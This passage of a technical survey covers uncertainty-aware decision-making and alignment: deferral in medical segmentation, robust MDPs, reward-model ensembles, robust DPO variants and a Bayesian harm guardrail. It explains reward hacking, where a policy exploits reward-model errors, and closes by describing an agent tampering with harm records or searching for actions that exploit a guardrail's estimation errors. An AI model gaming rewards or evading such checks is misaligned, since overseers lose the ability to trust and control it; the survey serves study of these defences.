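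Maganti then added noise and blur to the photographs and, in the strongest version, reduced their resolution too. The Dice score measures how much the predicted vessel mask overlaps with the true one, where 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above right ones.

| Corruption | Dice score | AUROC for errors | Reduction in error rate from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
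| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under strong corruption, the score still ranked errors better than chance, but after deferral the error rate among the accepted pixels was still three quarters of the original. Deferral helped even less under mild corruption, although the AUROC was almost the same, so AUROC alone doesn't show how useful a deferral rule will be.

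Natural shift did less damage. On photographs from two other datasets, the Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. Maganti concludes that the uncertainty signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data, but these results don't show that, and the conclusion conflicts with the corruption test. The main test set also has only 20 images.

Maganti suggests checking the AUROC on a few labelled images from each new site and, if it drops below about 0.70, flagging whole images instead of pixels. This would not catch a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background, which Maganti considers the most important failure to explain to clinicians.

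### Caution over many steps

Many decisions affect the choices that come later. A Markov decision process describes such problems with a set of states, the actions available in each, their costs, and the probability of each next state. A robust version replaces these transition probabilities with an ambiguity set 𝒬(s, a) for each state s and action a. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, mention such sets as a way to get policies with stronger guarantees out of distribution. The lowest worst-case cost from state s satisfies

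V(s) = min over a of max over P in 𝒬(s, a) of [cost(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′) V(s′)].

Suppose a clinic can remove a suspicious lesion, with a loss of 1, or monitor it for another month. Each month the lesion has a 50% chance of healing and a probability p of becoming dangerous, which has a loss of 20. Monitoring until one of these happens has an expected loss of 20p/(0.5 + p). If p is 2%, the expected loss is 0.77, so the clinic monitors. If the ambiguity set allows p to be as high as 4%, the worst-case expected loss is 1.48, so the clinic removes the lesion.

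Small ambiguities add up over many steps. A robot with a 1% chance of failure at each of 20 steps completes its task 82% of the time. If the chance could be 3% at every step, the worst-case success rate is 54%, but if it could be 3% at only one step, the worst-case rate is 80%. The formula above lets every state and action have its own worst case at once. This allows the problem to be solved one step at a time, but the result can be much too cautious.

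Another approach trains several networks to estimate the long-run value of each action and penalizes disagreement:

score(a) = mean value − k × standard deviation.

Suppose three networks estimate the value of action A at 9, 6 and 3, and all three estimate the value of B at 5. A has the higher mean, 6. But if the agent scores each action by its mean minus k standard deviations, with k = 0.5, A scores 4.8 and B scores 5, so the agent picks B.

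Penalizing actions whose value estimates differ between networks protects an agent that learns from a fixed set of past records. Without the penalty, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimated one, and it can't discover the mistake by trying the action. If the agent can collect new data, the same penalty can prevent learning, because the agent never tries the penalized action and the networks never get the data that would bring their estimates together.

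If A is worth 3, trying it ten times gives the agent 20 less in total than choosing B. If A is worth 9, the agent gains 4 on every later decision by switching to A. Exploration is sensible here unless one trial of A could destroy the robot. Pessimism is therefore most useful when mistakes are irreversible or new data are unavailable.

### Why optimization finds a reward model's errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that

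P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

A score difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring response. Training then changes the language model, here called the policy, to earn higher scores. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the original model.

Training a language model against a reward model creates its own distribution shift. The comparisons used to fit the reward model cover answers that the original language model tended to write, but training makes other, high-scoring answers more common. Some of these answers are good, but the reward model overrates others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this problem, known as reward hacking, as decision-making under a misspecified model, because the objective is first estimated from data and then optimized. The KL penalty limits how far the language model moves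 from the original, whether the change is an improvement or exploits an error in the reward model.

The effect appears even if the policy only writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both standard Gaussian. The highest of 32 scores averages 2.93, half from quality (1.46) and half from error. The answer with the highest true quality averages 2.07, so selecting by score loses about 0.6 of quality.

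Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a more general limit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. With K candidates and errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, the selected candidate's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error shared by all answers to the prompt. For v = 1, the limit is 2.6 with 32 candidates and 3.7 with 1,000.

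### Ensembles of reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Alternatives include a Laplace approximation over the last layer and a single network that predicts a mean and a variance. With an ensemble, the policy can maximize the mean score, the lowest score or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) cites several methods that optimize such lower confidence bounds.

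The penalty can also come from DRO. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, and connects caution about rewards with pessimism in learning from fixed records. If the reward distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², and the worst case may move away from it at a price of τ per unit of KL divergence, the worst-case reward is

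μ − s²/(2τ).

An ensemble estimates μ and s². But if four reward models all overrate confident-sounding answers by 3, the mean score is 3 too high and the disagreement is zero, so there is no penalty. If only one model makes this mistake, the mean is 0.75 too high and the standard deviation is 1.3, so the penalty can cancel the error.

Afrin and Shihab describe this by splitting each model's error into a shared part c and an independent part u. With J models,

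variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding models removes the independent part of the error variance but leaves Var(c), the variance of the shared error c. Disagreement among the models contains no information about c, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine it. If every answer's true quality were lower by some amount and the shared error higher by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.

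If all the models have the same error variance and an average correlation of ρ, J models are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which adding more models could never provide the equivalent of more than about 1.8 independent ones.

They also tested ways to combine five models on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Choosing by the minimum score and choosing with the disagreement penalty each gave 13, and using the best single model gave 9. None of these results was statistically clearly different from the result for the mean score. Averaged over all possible panels, five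 models did better than one by 2.8 percentage points and overstated quality less.

Afrin and Shihab also summarize earlier work with similar results. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembling doesn't remove errors that every member shares, and that it works better when the members already differ before fine-tuning. Gleave and Irving found that ensemble uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's error, and that using it to choose new comparisons was no better than choosing them at random.

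### Worst-case training on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the reference. Several recent methods extend DPO to optimize for the worst case over a set of possible distributions, but they differ in which distribution they treat as uncertain.

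Xu and colleagues (2025) put a Wasserstein or KL ball around the whole distribution of prompts, answer pairs and labels. Sahu and Wells also put a ball around the preference data, but they train the policy to match differences in reward. Under assumptions that include linear rewards, they prove that the squared error in the parameters shrinks at a rate of 1/n, the same as without robustness.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat only the labels as uncertain. They argue that developers can control the prompts and answers, while human disagreement persists however much data they collect. If a share q of annotators prefer the first answer, the worst-case share is

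q ± √(ρ q(1 − q)),

limited to between 0 and 1, with the sign that contradicts the policy's current preference. With ρ = 0.1 and a policy that favours the first answer, a 70% preference falls to 56% and a 99% preference to 96%. The policy thus learns less from divided opinions. If each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1 and the method changes nothing unless the developer first softens the labels.

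Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on preferences with a share α of the labels flipped. The table shows how often its answers beat the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by a reward model and by another language model.

| Flipped labels | DPO, reward model | Robust (ρ = 0.1), reward model | DPO, judge | Robust (ρ = 0.1), judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 27.2% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
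| 30% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 36.2% | 33.5% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 24.1% | 27.0% | 28.0% |

Robust training with this radius helped only when 60% of the labels were flipped. At that level, a response that is truly preferred 90% of the time is preferred in only 42% of the labels. Most labels therefore favor the wrong response, and a method can do better by learning less from them. With a smaller radius of 0.008, the robust method beat DPO on clean labels when scored by the reward model (32.6%), but not when scored by the judge (43.2%).

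In a second task, allocating calls in a maternal health programme, flipping 30% of the labels raised the robust method's win rate from 35.3% to 63.9%. Robustness can't explain why worse labels would improve a model, so these figures are probably very noisy.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) handles uncertainty about the mix of user groups by reweighting the groups, about the prompts within each group by perturbing their embeddings, and about the labels by allowing a share ρ of them to flip. Ordinary DPO keeps increasing the policy's margin between the two answers, but in *TPO* the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 5%, training stops increasing the implied preference once it reaches 95%.

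When all three shifts occurred together, the full method raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's worst-group accuracy from 76.4% with DPO to 79.9%. Protecting only against prompt changes achieved 79.7%, so the other two parts of the method added little. Without shift, the full method produced a larger gain, from 77.8% to 85.1%, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from general regularization.

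*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) treats the distribution over pieces of the policy's own answers as uncertain. The method splits each answer where the policy gave a token low probability, then gives more weight to pieces with high loss. Its chi-squared version raised accuracy from 18.0% to 22.4% on MATH-500 (competition problems) and from 73.2% to 78.7% on GSM8K (school problems close to the training data). The gain was only 0.8 points on a Spanish translation of the school problems, which is unsurprising because reweighting pieces of answers to the training prompts can't create Spanish text. Each result comes from a single training run.

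### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if a cautious estimate of that probability is above a threshold.

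Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 5% and 60% respectively. The posterior average is 1.7%. This is far too low if the third theory is true, so Bengio and colleagues look for an upper bound on the probability of harm instead.

Their first result assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which here is the third, with an estimate of 60%. They prove that after enough data, the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

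The second result allows the data to depend on earlier events, including the agent's own actions. Its method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones. The bound is the highest harm estimate among the theories kept. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the first two theories and the bound is 5%, while with α = 0.01, it keeps all three and the bound is 60%.

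The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. When this bound holds and α is smaller than that product, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

This approach handles ignorance that more of the same data can't remove. In Young's example, the guardrail would keep both values of the hidden bit J and use the more dangerous one. But the guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. If a new camera works like the old one under every theory considered, the guardrail can give a dangerous action a very low harm estimate and approve it.

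The bound becomes cautious when there are many theories. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions and "dies" if a reward is too high. The agent considers 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards. For a guarantee with 90% probability, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often. Intermediate values performed about as well as the plain posterior average, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer deaths.

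Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing death, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of dying.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles. Nobody knows how to compute such a posterior for realistic theories, or how to search it for the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check every action. People would also have to define harm, probably in ambiguous everyday language. To limit overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

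An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data, so evidence can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and its errors could make the estimate too low. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve could learn to find those errors, just as a policy finds errors in a reward model.
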